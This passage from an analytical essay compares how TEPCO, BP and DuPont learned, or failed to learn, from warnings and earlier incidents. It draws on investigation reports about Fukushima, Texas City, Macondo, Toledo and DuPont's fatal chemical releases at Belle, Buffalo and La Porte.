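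Onagawa was the closest of the four to the earthquake. Its planners had estimated a tsunami height of about 3 metres, much like TEPCO's, but they built far higher. People in the industry usually credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former Tohoku Electric vice-president who knew the region's history of tsunamis. TEPCO had cut its site down from a bluff about 30 metres high, partly to make pumping seawater cheaper. Even so, the coast at Onagawa sank by about a metre during the earthquake, leaving the site less than a metre above the wave. Flooding also knocked out two generators, and the plant kept only one of its five power lines.

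Tokai Daini is a better example of learning from a warning, because its operator, Japan Atomic Power, changed an existing plant. In 2007 Ibaraki, the prefecture where the plant stands, published a new tsunami estimate, and the company raised the wall around the seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. TEPCO looked at similar prefectural estimates and did nothing because they were below its own. Workers had not quite finished sealing the new wall when the tsunami came, and one pump flooded, which disabled one of three generators. The other two generators kept the reactor cool. According to evidence at the later criminal trial, Japan Atomic Power had also waterproofed buildings because of the Headquarters' warning, which TEPCO was still studying. These modest measures helped Tokai Daini withstand a modest tsunami, but the plant would probably not have survived a 13-metre wave.

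At Fukushima Daini, TEPCO staff laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable and replaced damaged pumps. The government inquiry found that they checked an alternative way of injecting water worked before switching to it. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 3, operators shut off the existing supply before making this check, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Daini still had outside power and working instruments, but the inquiry criticised Daiichi's response even after allowing for that.

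### Culture, regulation or science

The parliamentary commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and put most weight on regulation. In its view, the industry had captured its regulator, NISA. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and retired ministry officials took jobs at power companies. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, asked the companies to draft its justification for not requiring them to prepare for a long loss of power. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators made plants prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, and they later briefed NISA on the measures. NISA did not pass them on, though portable pumps and power supplies would also have helped after a flood. An International Atomic Energy Agency mission found that NISA had never reviewed TEPCO's 2002 tsunami study,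 according to the Greenpeace report *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)* ("Lessons of Fukushima").

In the preface to the English edition of the commission's report, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The cabinet-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations criticised culture in a narrower sense. It faulted TEPCO and NISA for believing that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, and TEPCO for lacking "a sense of urgency and imagination" about tsunamis. It was gentler on the government's disaster planners, whose decisions it thought reasonable to a certain extent. But it rejected the excuse that the tsunami was beyond assumptions, because such a tsunami was imaginable and officials had set their assumptions to exclude events they thought unlikely.

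In December 2011 TEPCO defended itself on scientific grounds, saying that the 2008 calculation rested on hypothetical assumptions. It gave much the same defence in its full report of June 2012. The defence had some merit, since official forecasts for the area went no higher than about magnitude 8. Four months later TEPCO changed its position and admitted that it could have prepared better. It said it had worried that new safety measures would alarm the public and encourage lawsuits.

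The neighbouring plants help test all three explanations. Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power had the same national culture, regulator and seismology as TEPCO. Those conditions may explain why nobody forced TEPCO to act, but not why the others acted and TEPCO did not. Decisions within the company have to be a large part of the answer. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, likewise treats the delay as a deferral by management and argues that executives should not override engineers' technical judgement without a valid reason when lives are at stake. However, four plants are a small sample, and two of the outcomes depended heavily on ground levels chosen decades earlier.

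Judges have also been divided. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned this in 2025. The same year the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, a former head of the nuclear division, on criminal charges. The criminal courts had considered whether the warning was firm enough to oblige executives to stop the reactors. Much weaker evidence would have justified sealing doors and putting a spare generator on higher ground. Those measures might not have kept the water out, but the National Research Council thought they might have reduced the damage and given operators more time.

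### Security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power and can apply new standards to old plants. The Authority made operators prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, and for volcanoes, tornadoes and terrorism. TEPCO brought in foreign advisers to monitor its reforms. Yamaguchi reports that it also added filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In December 2017 the Authority ruled that Units 6 and 7 met the new standards.

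The next failure was in site security. On 20 September 2020 a TEPCO employee who could not find his own pass took a colleague's and used it to enter the main control room. Guards doubted that he matched the card but let him through, and one of them changed the identity record to match him. In early 2021 TEPCO also reported that intruder detectors had been out of order at many places around the site. Inspectors found that its substitute measures had been inadequate for over a month at several of them. The Authority gave the case its most serious rating and in April 2021 banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the station, which prevented it from starting a reactor.

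In its reforms after 2011, TEPCO had urged staff to question what they saw, but it focused mainly on reactor accidents. Security staff worked apart from everyone else, and secrecy rules kept their problems from managers who might have acted. Secrecy about guards and detectors is necessary, but it also hides faults that colleagues and neighbours might otherwise notice.

Staff at the new regulator also failed to pass on information promptly. They knew about the borrowed pass within a day but did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. By then the commissioners had broadly approved new operating rules that included TEPCO's safety promises, three days after the incident. Still, the Authority kept the world's largest nuclear station closed over matters that had harmed nobody, which NISA is very unlikely to have done. TEPCO replaced detectors, spent more on security and gave senior managers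 more responsibility for it. The Authority lifted the ban in December 2023.

The governor of Niigata, the prefecture where the station is located, approved a restart in November 2025, although a survey had found residents split. On 17 January 2026, an alarm that should sound when operators withdraw two or more control rods failed a test at Unit 6. TEPCO reported this to the regulator and postponed the restart by a day, according to Qazinform's *Japan restarts 1st reactor at world's largest nuclear plant since Fukushima*. The reactor started on 21 January, and a day later another alarm sounded in the control-rod monitoring system. Staff replaced electrical parts, but this did not help. TEPCO then shut the reactor down to investigate, according to MeteoWeb's *Nucleare, fermato il riavvio della centrale Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2026). It tried again in February, according to News On Japan's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa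 Nuclear Plant Restarted*, and by June the plant was in operation. Two faults in a week are not reassuring after 14 years of preparation, but TEPCO disclosed both and stopped for the second, whereas in 1978 it had hidden a control-rod incident.

TEPCO had planned to restart Unit 7 in August 2029, but said in November 2026 that it would miss that date by more than a year. UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world's largest nuclear plant* attributes the delay to weak concrete discovered in the reactor building in September. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026), a Turkish report, attributes it to late work on a separate anti-terrorism facility. The second explanation is more likely, because the reactor building dates from the 1990s, while the anti-terrorism facility is still under construction.

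Okuyama considers TEPCO only partway through its reform. The rest of the industry also has further to go in keeping honest records than the 2003 reforms, which covered equipment inspections, might suggest. In January 2026 Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant, admitted problems with the earthquake data behind its application to restart two reactors there. Qazinform reports that the company had selected favourable data. According to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), the Authority announced in July that Chubu had also tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began. In September the company withdrew the application, and its president and chairman resigned.

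## BP: from Grangemouth to Texas City, Macondo and Toledo

In 2000, the British oil company BP had three incidents in two weeks at Grangemouth, its complex in Scotland. Its regulator investigated thoroughly and told BP's headquarters in writing what to change, whereas TEPCO's regulator rarely pressed TEPCO before 2011. Less than five years after the Grangemouth incidents, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. BP promised large reforms, but in 2010 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and in 2022 two workers died at its Toledo refinery after an overflow that resembled the one at Texas City.

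### Three incidents at Grangemouth

Grangemouth combined a refinery, chemical plants and the end of a North Sea oil pipeline. On 29 May 2000 much of the site lost power. *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the outage to a buried cable that somebody had damaged while digging a trench. When the cable failed, the nearest circuit breaker did not trip, because small plastic inserts had disconnected its relay. Breakers further away then cut off power to a much larger area.

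The power failure led to the other two incidents. Drainage pumps stopped, and water flooded a tunnel containing a steam pipe. Workers closed a drain on the pipe to inspect it safely, and nobody reopened it. Water collected inside, and on 7 June the pipe burst beside a public road. Three days later, a pipe joint gave way as operators were restarting a unit that had shut down in the power failure, and the escaping vapour caught fire. The joint had been fitted wrongly in the 1950s. Changes to the unit in the late 1990s had made it unreliable, and each extra shutdown and restart strained the joint further. According to a summary by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, nobody had communicated or investigated earlier vibration problems at the same place.

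The only casualty was a dog walker who injured some ribs after tripping over the dog. HSE attributed the lack of other casualties largely to good fortune. In 2002, a court fined two BP companies a total of £1 million.

HSE considered BP's group-wide safety policies good and concluded that the three incidents would not have occurred if the site had followed them consistently. But until April 2000 three separate businesses had run the site, which made it harder for them to share lessons. HSE also found that neither BP Group nor the site's managers had intervened early enough as performance got worse. The site's very low rate of personal injuries had made managers too optimistic about process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases), a mistake HSE had also seen at other companies. HSE found no evidence that low investment or staff cuts had caused the incidents, as many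 people suspected.

In February 2001 HSE recommended that BP's headquarters develop measures of major hazards, direct audits at them, look for patterns in regulators' letters, and send a team to any site where performance was getting worse, before an accident happened. BP replied that it had held a workshop, put the lessons on a computer system open to its staff, and planned to report two new measures of process safety to headquarters. This was a reasonable start, but in Carroll's terms the computer entry was only an advertisement for the lesson. HSE had also asked BP to spread the findings to its other British sites, but had no power over BP's refineries in the United States.

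### How the tower overflowed at Texas City

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. The fullest account of the explosion there is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The accident began on 23 March 2005 in a 170-foot tower that separated lighter petrol ingredients from heavier ones. Liquid should have filled only the bottom few feet. The level gauge covered a five-foot range near the base, so it could not show how far the liquid had risen above that range.

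During the night, an operator began filling the tower for a restart after maintenance and filled it past the top of the gauge. One high-level alarm sounded, but an independent second alarm failed. The operator then stopped, left one vague line in the logbook, and went home an hour early. Managers at a morning meeting understood that the restart would not go ahead because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the crew. At 9:51 the day operator resumed filling the tower with the outlet valve closed, apparently because of a misunderstanding about which tank was full.

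| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

Technicians had calibrated the gauge for a liquid of the wrong density, so its reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense, even though the tower was filling. The operator was used to seeing the level drop during a restart and trusted the reading. At Three Mile Island, the level had instead risen while the reactor was losing water.

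The crew could have discovered the problem without a gauge. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, or roughly 580 gallons a minute. In the 188 minutes before any left, this came to

580 × 188 ≈ 109,000 gallons,

which is about 70% of the tower's entire volume. But BP had not taught operators to make this calculation, and the control-room display did not make the imbalance obvious. The day operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was also running two other units. The only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and BP sent no replacement.

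Shortly before one o'clock the crew opened the outlet. This was the right thing to do, but it came too late and at first made matters worse. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in, so the tower's contents expanded further. At 1:14 they spilled over the top into a pipe leading down to three relief valves. The valves opened for six minutes and sent about 52,000 gallons to a drum and vent stack that together could hold less than half that amount. Some went into the sewer, and the rest shot out of the stack. The vapour exploded at 1:20, probably after an idling pickup truck ignited it. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the drum.

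### What people at Texas City already knew

The Board found eight serious incidents involving the same drum and stack between 1994 and 2004, two of them with fires. In the first, in February 1994, operators overfilled a different tower in the same unit while its gauge stuck at 91%. The Board's summary says the companies investigated none of the eight, but a later chapter says they investigated three. Nobody treated the incidents as a pattern. In July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales also began with an overfilled tower and misleading instruments. HSE's report recommended automatic devices to stop such overfilling. BP reviewed the report in 1997–98, but the tower at Texas City had no automatic shutoff.

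The crew's departures from procedure that day were also routine. Operators usually filled the tower well above the prescribed level to keep the furnace from running dry, and most of the tower's 19 restarts in the previous five years had deviated from the written procedure. This is an example of normalisation of deviance. A computer system should have alerted managers to unsafe readings, but it had no limit set for this tower's level, and staff had never activated its reports.

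Amoco had known since at least 1977 that stacks open to the air were undesirable. Its standard required refineries to replace them during major modifications, ideally with a flare, which burns off escaping gas. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment. In 2002 engineers building a new flare asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve this unit too. The refinery manager chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000. Connecting the unit would have cost more than that, but the explosion cost more than $1.5 billion.

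In September 2004, somebody at BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana forwarded Texas City's process safety manager an email about weaknesses in the method for deciding where trailers could safely stand. Staff at Texas City dismissed the warning because their checklist mentioned a distance of 350 feet, at which the risk of death was very low. But for trailers closer than that, the checklist only required further analysis. The same month, a team reviewing one such trailer did not know how to do the analysis and attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Nine more trailers followed without any review. The lesson reached the right person in time, but Texas City did not apply it, which is the sixth of the seven steps.

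Texas City was short of money, unlike Grangemouth. In 1999 executives in London called for a 25% cut in fixed costs, and BP sought another 25% cut in 2005. Between 1998 and 2004 the refinery's training department shrank from 28 people to eight. The department's head later wrote that BP could have given every unit several simulators for what the explosion cost.

The managers knew that the refinery was dangerous. In January 2005 the consultants Telos gave them a frank survey in which staff blamed accidents on understaffing and said that cuts had gone beyond safe levels. Telos had never seen a site where so many workers felt that they might die that day. The refinery listed "Texas City kills someone" among its key risks for 2005. But the managers had no specific idea of where a fatal accident might happen. A 2003 study of the site's 80 greatest risks had included neither this unit nor any of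 the vent stacks.

Auditors had also found general weaknesses, including inadequate training and poor analysis of incidents, but the refinery was slow to act on such findings. In 1993 safety reviewers asked for a check on whether the unit's relief valves were large enough. An engineer closed the request after wrongly concluding that a contractor had examined all the pipes from the valves. The contractor had left out the one from this tower. A second review in 2003 led to another request for a check, due on 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

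OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mainly after deaths, but like BP it had not recognised the danger of an explosion. It chose sites for inspection largely by their injury rates, which do not measure that danger. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million. BP's own investigators stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Those failures were real, but such failures had become normal at the refinery.

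### The Baker Panel

In August 2005 the Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent study of its safety culture and corporate oversight. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. Its 11 members included safety researchers, a trade unionist and a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The panel examined how BP managed process safety at all five of its American refineries, but the causes of the explosion were outside its remit. Members visited the refineries, held public meetings nearby, interviewed hundreds of people and surveyed the workforce. They also had technical consultants review each site.

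The Panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries, but the sites differed in how freely people could speak. Cherry Point in Washington had a very open and trusting atmosphere, and Carson in California had a generally good one. Texas City, Whiting and Toledo lacked such an atmosphere, although the Panel saw improvement at Texas City and Whiting. Cherry Point also trained its operators on simulators, which Texas City had declined to buy, so, as at FENOC, a good practice at one site had not spread to another.

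BP's board had not ensured that management had a complete and effective system for process safety. The Safety Board added that no director was responsible for checking the company's programmes to prevent major accidents. The Panel also criticised the chief executive, John Browne, and believed that process safety would have been better if he had led on it as strongly as on environmental issues (MarketWatch, 2007).

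The Panel concluded that BP had missed an opportunity after Grangemouth to make lasting changes across the company. HSE had told BP to measure major hazards as well as injuries, and BP had said that it was doing so. Six years later, the Panel found that BP's system still did "not effectively measure and monitor process safety performance" at its American refineries. BP had interpreted its improving injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

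The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time employees in a year. Most of these injuries are falls, cuts and the like, which have little to do with corroded pipes or faulty gauges. BP's version also gave a death the same weight as any other injury. Suppose that a refinery with 1,800 employees halves its rate from 1.5 to 0.75, so that 27 injuries a year become 13 or 14. Suppose that neglected maintenance meanwhile raises the yearly chance of a fatal explosion from 1% to 5%. (These figures are invented.) The chance of five years without an explosion is still

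0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

In about three cases out of four, then, a director who looked only at injuries would see five years of steady improvement while the refinery became five times as dangerous. Leaks, overdue inspections and failed alarm tests are more useful measures because they can be precursors of an explosion. But a manager can meet a target for overdue inspections by recording them as done when they were not, and the refinery had already recorded emergency drills as established although auditors could find no sign of them.

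The Panel worked after the explosion, which probably affected what staff told its members and what they looked for. It did not study other companies' refineries in the same way, so it could not tell whether BP was worse than its rivals, and it said such problems were unlikely to be confined to BP. However, it also found serious weaknesses at the four refineries it examined that had not exploded.

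BP accepted the Panel's ten recommendations, including one for an independent monitor who would report to its board for at least five years, much longer than the monitor at Millstone had stayed. The Safety Board also called for a director with expertise in process safety. In November 2010, after the Macondo blowout, BP appointed Frank Bowman, a former naval officer who had served on the Panel, to its board.

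### Decentralisation and bonuses

Hopkins (2008) argues in *Failure to learn* that BP's structure made it hard for the company to learn. BP had divided itself into business units whose leaders could run them much as they liked, provided they met targets agreed with headquarters. The leaders' bonuses depended mostly on profit and costs, and the safety part depended on injuries. The engineers who understood major hazards worked for these same leaders, so bad news had to pass through someone who would lose by acting on it.

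Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* describes how the process safety manager at Texas City reported to a health and safety manager who concentrated on personal injuries, the only safety measure in the incentive scheme. BP had a corporate vice-president for health and safety, but the process safety manager had no reporting line to that office.

There is a serious case for decentralised control. HSE accepted that, in a group with many businesses in many countries, the companies running the sites had to bear the main responsibility for high standards. Local managers know their equipment and can act quickly. A person who runs a site is also clearly accountable for it, whereas a large head office can blur responsibility. Cherry Point had a good culture under the same corporate structure as Texas City, and at Grangemouth the separately run pipeline business was more careful than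 the refinery.

These examples show that a site can do well when left alone, but not how its good habits could spread to other sites. BP also kept central control of money. London demanded a 25% cut and left each refinery to judge whether it was safe. Engineers Ireland quotes Hopkins's advice for finding out what matters to an organisation: "look at what it centralises". I think Hopkins's argument is the stronger one, provided that companies centralise only the standards for major hazards and the people who check them, and local managers still run the plant.

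An article published by IChemE recommends that engineers responsible for major hazards report through their own line to the chief executive and get no bonus for production, profit or cutting costs. According to the article, BP adopted this design after the Macondo accident and its process safety improved significantly. But BP changed much else after 2010, so it is hard to tell how much the new reporting line contributed.

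### Transocean's near miss in the North Sea

BP owned most of the Macondo well, but Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling company, owned the Deepwater Horizon rig and employed most of its drilling crew. Transocean worked for many oil companies, so it could carry lessons between them, as Babcock & Wilcox could between its customers.

While a crew drills a well, the weight of the drilling mud holds the oil and gas down. At the end of the work, the crew replaces much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, and then relies on a barrier such as cement or a valve. If the barrier fails, oil and gas start to push upwards. The crew can notice this because more fluid comes out of the well than they pump in.

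On 23 December 2009 Transocean's rig Sedco 711 was completing a well for Shell in the North Sea. The crew had tested a valve deep in the well and accepted it as a sound barrier. They were pumping in seawater when the valve failed, as Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711* recounts. Fluid shot out across the deck and workers ran to the lifeboats, but the crew closed the well. Nobody was hurt, and only three barrels of drilling fluid spilled into the sea. The lesson was that a barrier can fail after passing a test, so the crew must keep watching the well.

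On 20 April 2010, 118 days later, the Deepwater Horizon's crew were replacing mud with seawater at Macondo. They and BP's supervisors had accepted a test of the cement despite abnormal pressure readings. According to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), oil and gas then flowed for almost an hour before anyone intervened. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of large valves on the sea floor, some of the oil and gas had already passed it. The rig's piping carried this to a separator on board rather than over the side. The explosion and fire killed 11 people.

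Accounts differ on how much of the North Sea lesson had reached the crew. Transocean's executives had held conference calls about the near miss, and the company had changed its well-safety policy. Fox News' *Safety warning preceded gulf rig blast* (2015), a republished *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that a ten-page memo of 5 April warned the crew not to be complacent. However, according to Process Engineering's *Silent killer on Deepwater Horizon*, the national commission on the oil spill concluded that Transocean had not adequately communicated the lesson. The commission found that neither a presentation about the near miss nor an advisory sent to North Sea rigs in April had reached the crew. This finding carries more weight because the commission traced particular documents. Even if a memo arrived, it did not change how the crew watched the well, so it would not count as cross-site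 learning.

Transocean argued that the two rigs were doing different kinds of work, but both crews relaxed their watch at the same stage because they trusted a barrier. One real difference was that the barrier was a valve in the North Sea and cement at Macondo. Another was that the North Sea test had looked good, while the Macondo test should have worried everybody and, if anything, gave that crew more reason to keep watching.

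BP had also missed a warning. On 8 March oil or gas had entered the Macondo well itself, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports the Safety Board's conclusion that both companies had experienced near misses with useful lessons. Transocean did not cooperate with the Board, but welcomed its recognition that the company was committed to personal safety. On the day of the blowout, senior managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

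### The overflow at Toledo

In September 2022 BP operated the Toledo refinery in Ohio, which it owned jointly with Husky. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023) describes how naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, began to fill a drum on the evening of 20 September. The drum fed fuel gas to the refinery's boilers and furnaces and should have contained only vapour. Liquid overflowed into the pipes, and some of the furnaces began to smoke. Two employees, brothers, tried to drain the drum. Naphtha escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited and killed them both. Insurance Journal (2024) puts the release at more than 23,000 pounds and the property damage at about $597 million.

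In the 12 hours before the fire, the control-room operators faced 3,712 alarms, about five a minute, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that these delayed their response. BP had long known about this type of problem. HSE had recommended better alarm handling after the Milford Haven explosion, and in 2000 it found that BP had reviewed this advice at Grangemouth but had not finished the work.

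Toledo had also had its own near miss in 2019, when naphtha began to fill the same drum after a refinery-wide disturbance. The site reported the event, and BP's investigators identified warning signs of a catastrophic incident, but they did not propose any action to keep naphtha out of the drum.

The Board saw similarities between the overflows at Toledo and Texas City. In both, liquid filled equipment, overflowed into pipes meant for vapour, and formed a flammable cloud. However, the Texas City overflow happened while a unit was restarting, and the Toledo overflow happened during an upset. A closer match had occurred at Whiting in December 2005, nine months after Texas City. Operators there overfilled a tower during a restart with a faulty level gauge and a closed outlet. Liquid entered the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. BP's team recommended adding another level gauge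 and repairing two pressure indicators.

After Texas City, BP moved trailers away from danger and promised to remove every open vent stack that handled flammable material at its five American refineries. An inspector could find and count those trailers and stacks. It is harder to check whether every site has considered where else liquid could overflow into a system built for vapour, and Toledo evidently lacked an adequate safeguard against this. BP sold its share of the refinery in 2023, so the Board addressed its 2024 recommendations for the site to the new owner, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024).

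## DuPont: fatal releases at Belle, Buffalo and La Porte

Unlike BP, which had no effective company-wide way of checking process safety, the American chemical company DuPont had a detailed corporate system for it and sold that system to other companies through a consulting branch founded in 1968. In 2013 the National Safety Council gave DuPont an award for excellence in health and safety. Yet between January 2010 and November 2014, accidents at three DuPont plants killed six people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which had also investigated Texas City, examined all three. DuPont is therefore a good test of whether a strong corporate system is enough to prevent fatal accidents.

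### The maintenance game

DuPont's reputation had some basis. Its injury rates had long been well below the industry average, and in the early 1990s it made an unusually thoughtful attempt to change how its plants maintained equipment. It had compared itself with its competitors and found that it spent more on maintenance than the best of them, but its equipment ran less of the time.

*Playing the Maintenance Game* (Carroll, Sterman and Marcus, 1998) describes what happens when a plant cuts its maintenance budget. Mechanics still have to repair whatever breaks, so they give up planned work such as inspections, and more equipment then breaks. Emergency repairs cost more than planned ones, which puts the budget under even more pressure. A DuPont team built a computer model of this cycle and turned it into a board game, because managers learned more from playing than from looking at a model.

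The players run a plant together, one in charge of operations, one of maintenance and one of spare parts. The pumps develop defects with use. The team can stop a pump for planned repairs, which loses production now, or keep it running and risk a breakdown later. Teams that cut planned work usually do better for the first few rounds and then fall behind. Players see this happen in an afternoon. In a real plant it takes years, and the manager who made the cuts may have moved on before the breakdowns start.

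Sterman later reported that pumps at the plants using the programme ran 12% longer between failures each time operating experience doubled, and that maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants outside the programme, the improvement was 5% and costs rose by 7%. The plants that joined may well have had keener managers, so the game probably explains only part of the difference. Carroll and colleagues count the game as a rare example of deep learning in the chemical industry.

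However, maintaining pumps increases a plant's production, while replacing a hose before it bursts has no visible benefit. The Belle plant stopped making these replacements.

### Belle: the hose and the alarm

DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, had three releases within 33 hours on 22 and 23 January 2010, according to the CSB. On the first morning, operators found that 2,000 pounds of methyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas, had leaked over five days. The next morning a pipe leaked oleum, a very strong form of sulphuric acid. That afternoon phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, sprayed a worker, who died the following evening.

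The methyl chloride leak began when a rupture disc, a thin plate designed to burst before the pressure gets dangerous, gave way. A sensor on the disc set off an alarm in the control room, but such sensors had often given false alarms and the operators assumed this was another. They learned of the leak only when a separate gas detector sounded five days later. In its 2011 report on Belle, the CSB traced the mistake to DuPont's own hazard review, which had approved an alarm too unreliable for the job.

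The operators had reason to assume the alarm was false. If 19 out of 20 alarms from a sensor are false (an invented figure), the next one probably is too, but a one-in-20 chance of a flammable gas leak is easily worth a short walk to check. The earlier false alarms were the precursor to this incident. Each showed that the plant was losing a safeguard, but staff had learned to live with them instead of getting the sensor replaced.

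The phosgene came from a flexible hose that connected a one-ton cylinder to the process. The hose had a Teflon lining inside a braid of stainless steel. Phosgene slowly seeps through Teflon and corrodes the steel, so the plant's rule was to replace each hose every month. The hose that burst had been in use for about seven months.

The plant seems to have missed the hose replacements without anyone deciding to skip them. It relied on maintenance software to schedule them, and staff could change the schedule without approval. The software did not automatically order a new hose when one was due, and the plant had no second way of checking. A manager reading the list of overdue jobs would not have seen the missed replacements, because a job the software never created would not appear on it.

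DuPont had two other warnings about the hoses. In 1987 one of its own experts had recommended making them from Monel, a nickel alloy that would cost more at first but last longer and be safer. A few hours before the fatal release, a similar hose at the plant nearly failed. Workers dealt with it, but the plant's system for reporting near misses did not alert supervisors in time for anyone to check the other hose. The plant also had not made sure that workers understood how liquid phosgene trapped in a closed hose expands as it warms.

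### Buffalo: a test of the wrong air

On 9 November 2010 a contractor was welding on top of a tank at DuPont's plant in Buffalo, New York, when vinyl fluoride vapour inside the tank exploded. The explosion killed the welder and injured a foreman. DuPont used vinyl fluoride, a flammable gas, to make plastic film.

DuPont required a permit for hot work, which means welding and anything else that could start a fire, and staff tested the air for flammable gas before issuing one. However, they tested the air above the tank but not inside it. The tank was out of service, but an overflow pipe still connected it to tanks that were running, and vinyl fluoride had come through the pipe. DuPont's earlier hazard analysis had wrongly concluded that the gas could not reach a flammable level in these tanks, so staff had little reason to test the air inside.

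In 2010, before the Buffalo accident, the CSB published a bulletin about 11 fatal hot-work accidents at other companies, many of them involving tanks, and stressed the need to test for gas. Unlike Belle, where the plant stopped following an adequate rule, Buffalo had a permit procedure that staff could follow and still miss the danger. The CSB afterwards asked DuPont to require tests inside tanks.

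### La Porte: how draining became routine

At La Porte, Texas, DuPont made an insecticide from methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical that smells of rotten cabbage. In 2011 the plant installed a $20 million incinerator to burn its waste gas. CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) begins its account of the accident with this incinerator. Liquid collected at low points in the pipe leading to it and raised the pressure in other equipment. The designers had not included a vessel to catch the liquid.

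The plant gave operators daily instructions to drain the pipe by hand, inside the production building, rather than altering it. The liquid was thought to be mostly water, and draining it brought the pressure down every time. DuPont had not reviewed the hazards of this practice, written a proper procedure for it or told operators to wear breathing equipment. This was normalisation of deviance, though the operators were following the plant's instructions.

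In the same year, a team reviewing the unit's hazards noticed that water could get into the methyl mercaptan supply pipe and form an ice-like solid called a hydrate. The team gave this the lowest risk rating, reasoning that heating the pipe would clear the blockage. It did not work out how to heat the pipe safely or where the liquid would go afterwards. Because of the low rating, DuPont's rules required no further action.

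The blockage happened in November 2014, after a mishap with another chemical had shut the unit down during cold weather. On 14 November engineers worked out that hydrate was the likely cause and asked operators to run hot water over the pipe. Methyl mercaptan expands when heated, so operators opened valves to let it escape into the waste-gas pipe. They did this without a hazard review or a written procedure.

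Early the next morning the blockage cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan poured into the waste-gas pipe. High-pressure alarms began at 2:51. The night crew thought the high pressure was the usual problem with water, and somebody, probably the shift supervisor, went to the third floor and opened the drain valves. About 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan escaped, killing the supervisor and three operators. Two of the operators had gone in to help their colleagues, and one of those two was trying to rescue his brother.

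The building's gas detectors had set off 32 alarms in the 17 hours before the release. Staff attributed these to the work on the blocked pipe. According to the Texas Tribune (2015), investigators also found that detectors had gone off a few days before the release and that nobody had reported or investigated this.

The smell made the danger harder to recognise. People can smell methyl mercaptan at two parts per billion, but it becomes immediately dangerous at about 150 parts per million, a concentration

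150,000 ÷ 2 = 75,000

times higher. Workers therefore smelled it almost every day without harm, and several came to think that it was not very dangerous. At high concentrations the nose also soon stops detecting it.

DuPont's corporate standard listed methyl mercaptan as highly toxic, and its training covered most of what went wrong that night. The CSB found a wide gap between these written rules and what people did:

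| Rule or recommendation | Practice at La Porte |
|---|---|
| Wear breathing apparatus when responding to a gas alarm | Staff looked for leaks without it |
| Do not use smell to find a leak | Operators sniffed to confirm leaks |
| Restrict access to the building when its fans are broken | Nobody had defined "restricted", and people went in without protection |
| Review changes to the process before making them | Operators connected the blocked pipe to the waste-gas pipe without a review |

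One weakness was in the corporate standard itself, which let plants set gas alarms above the legal exposure limit. La Porte's alarms went off at 25 parts per million, when the limit was 10, and appeared only on a screen in the control room. No light or siren warned the three operators who first ran to help that the building was full of gas.

### Audits that checked the paperwork

Auditors had looked at both the building's fans and its gas detectors. In 2009 they found no record that anyone had tested whether the fans moved enough fresh air through the building, and they recommended regular tests. The plant set up a recurring work order for the tests in its maintenance software and closed the action item in March 2010.

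The first test, due that November, took place two years late because nobody was responsible for it. Staff then measured the air flow on one side of the building without deciding what result would be acceptable. They never tested the other side, where the release later happened. DuPont tracked how long each corrective action took to close, which rewarded the plant for closing this one as soon as it had a plan.

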